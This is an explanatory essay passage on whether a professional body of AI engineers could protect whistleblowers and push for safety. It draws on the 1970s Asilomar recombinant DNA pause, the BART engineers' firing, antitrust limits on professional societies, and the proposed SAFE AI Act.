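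Biologists paused some of their own research before there were official rules on it. In July 1974, a group of prominent researchers asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the following February to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976. But most of these biologists worked at universities, which had no shareholders who could lose money from a delay.

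Professional bodies are much worse at protecting someone's job. In 1972 the Bay Area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. Later that year a train failed to stop at Fremont and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers supported the three in court and later gave them an award, but it couldn't make BART take them back, and they settled the case for money. A union with a contract could have taken the dismissals to an arbitrator.

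A professional body would also have to be careful about asking companies to slow down. American antitrust law lets unions take some collective actions that would be illegal for a group of businesses, but professional societies don't have as broad an exemption. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. An AI body could safely publish research on containment or ask Congress for a limit on training, but an agreement among its members to delay every company's next model could violate antitrust law.

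The body could also train people to assist investigators, help define a near miss, and review draft rules, drawing on the knowledge of people who run the tests. When Representative Don Beyer and the other sponsors released their outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, he said they were still seeking advice from experts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Even fifty engineers from several companies could send the sponsors a draft clause giving staff a place in every investigation and protecting what they say there.
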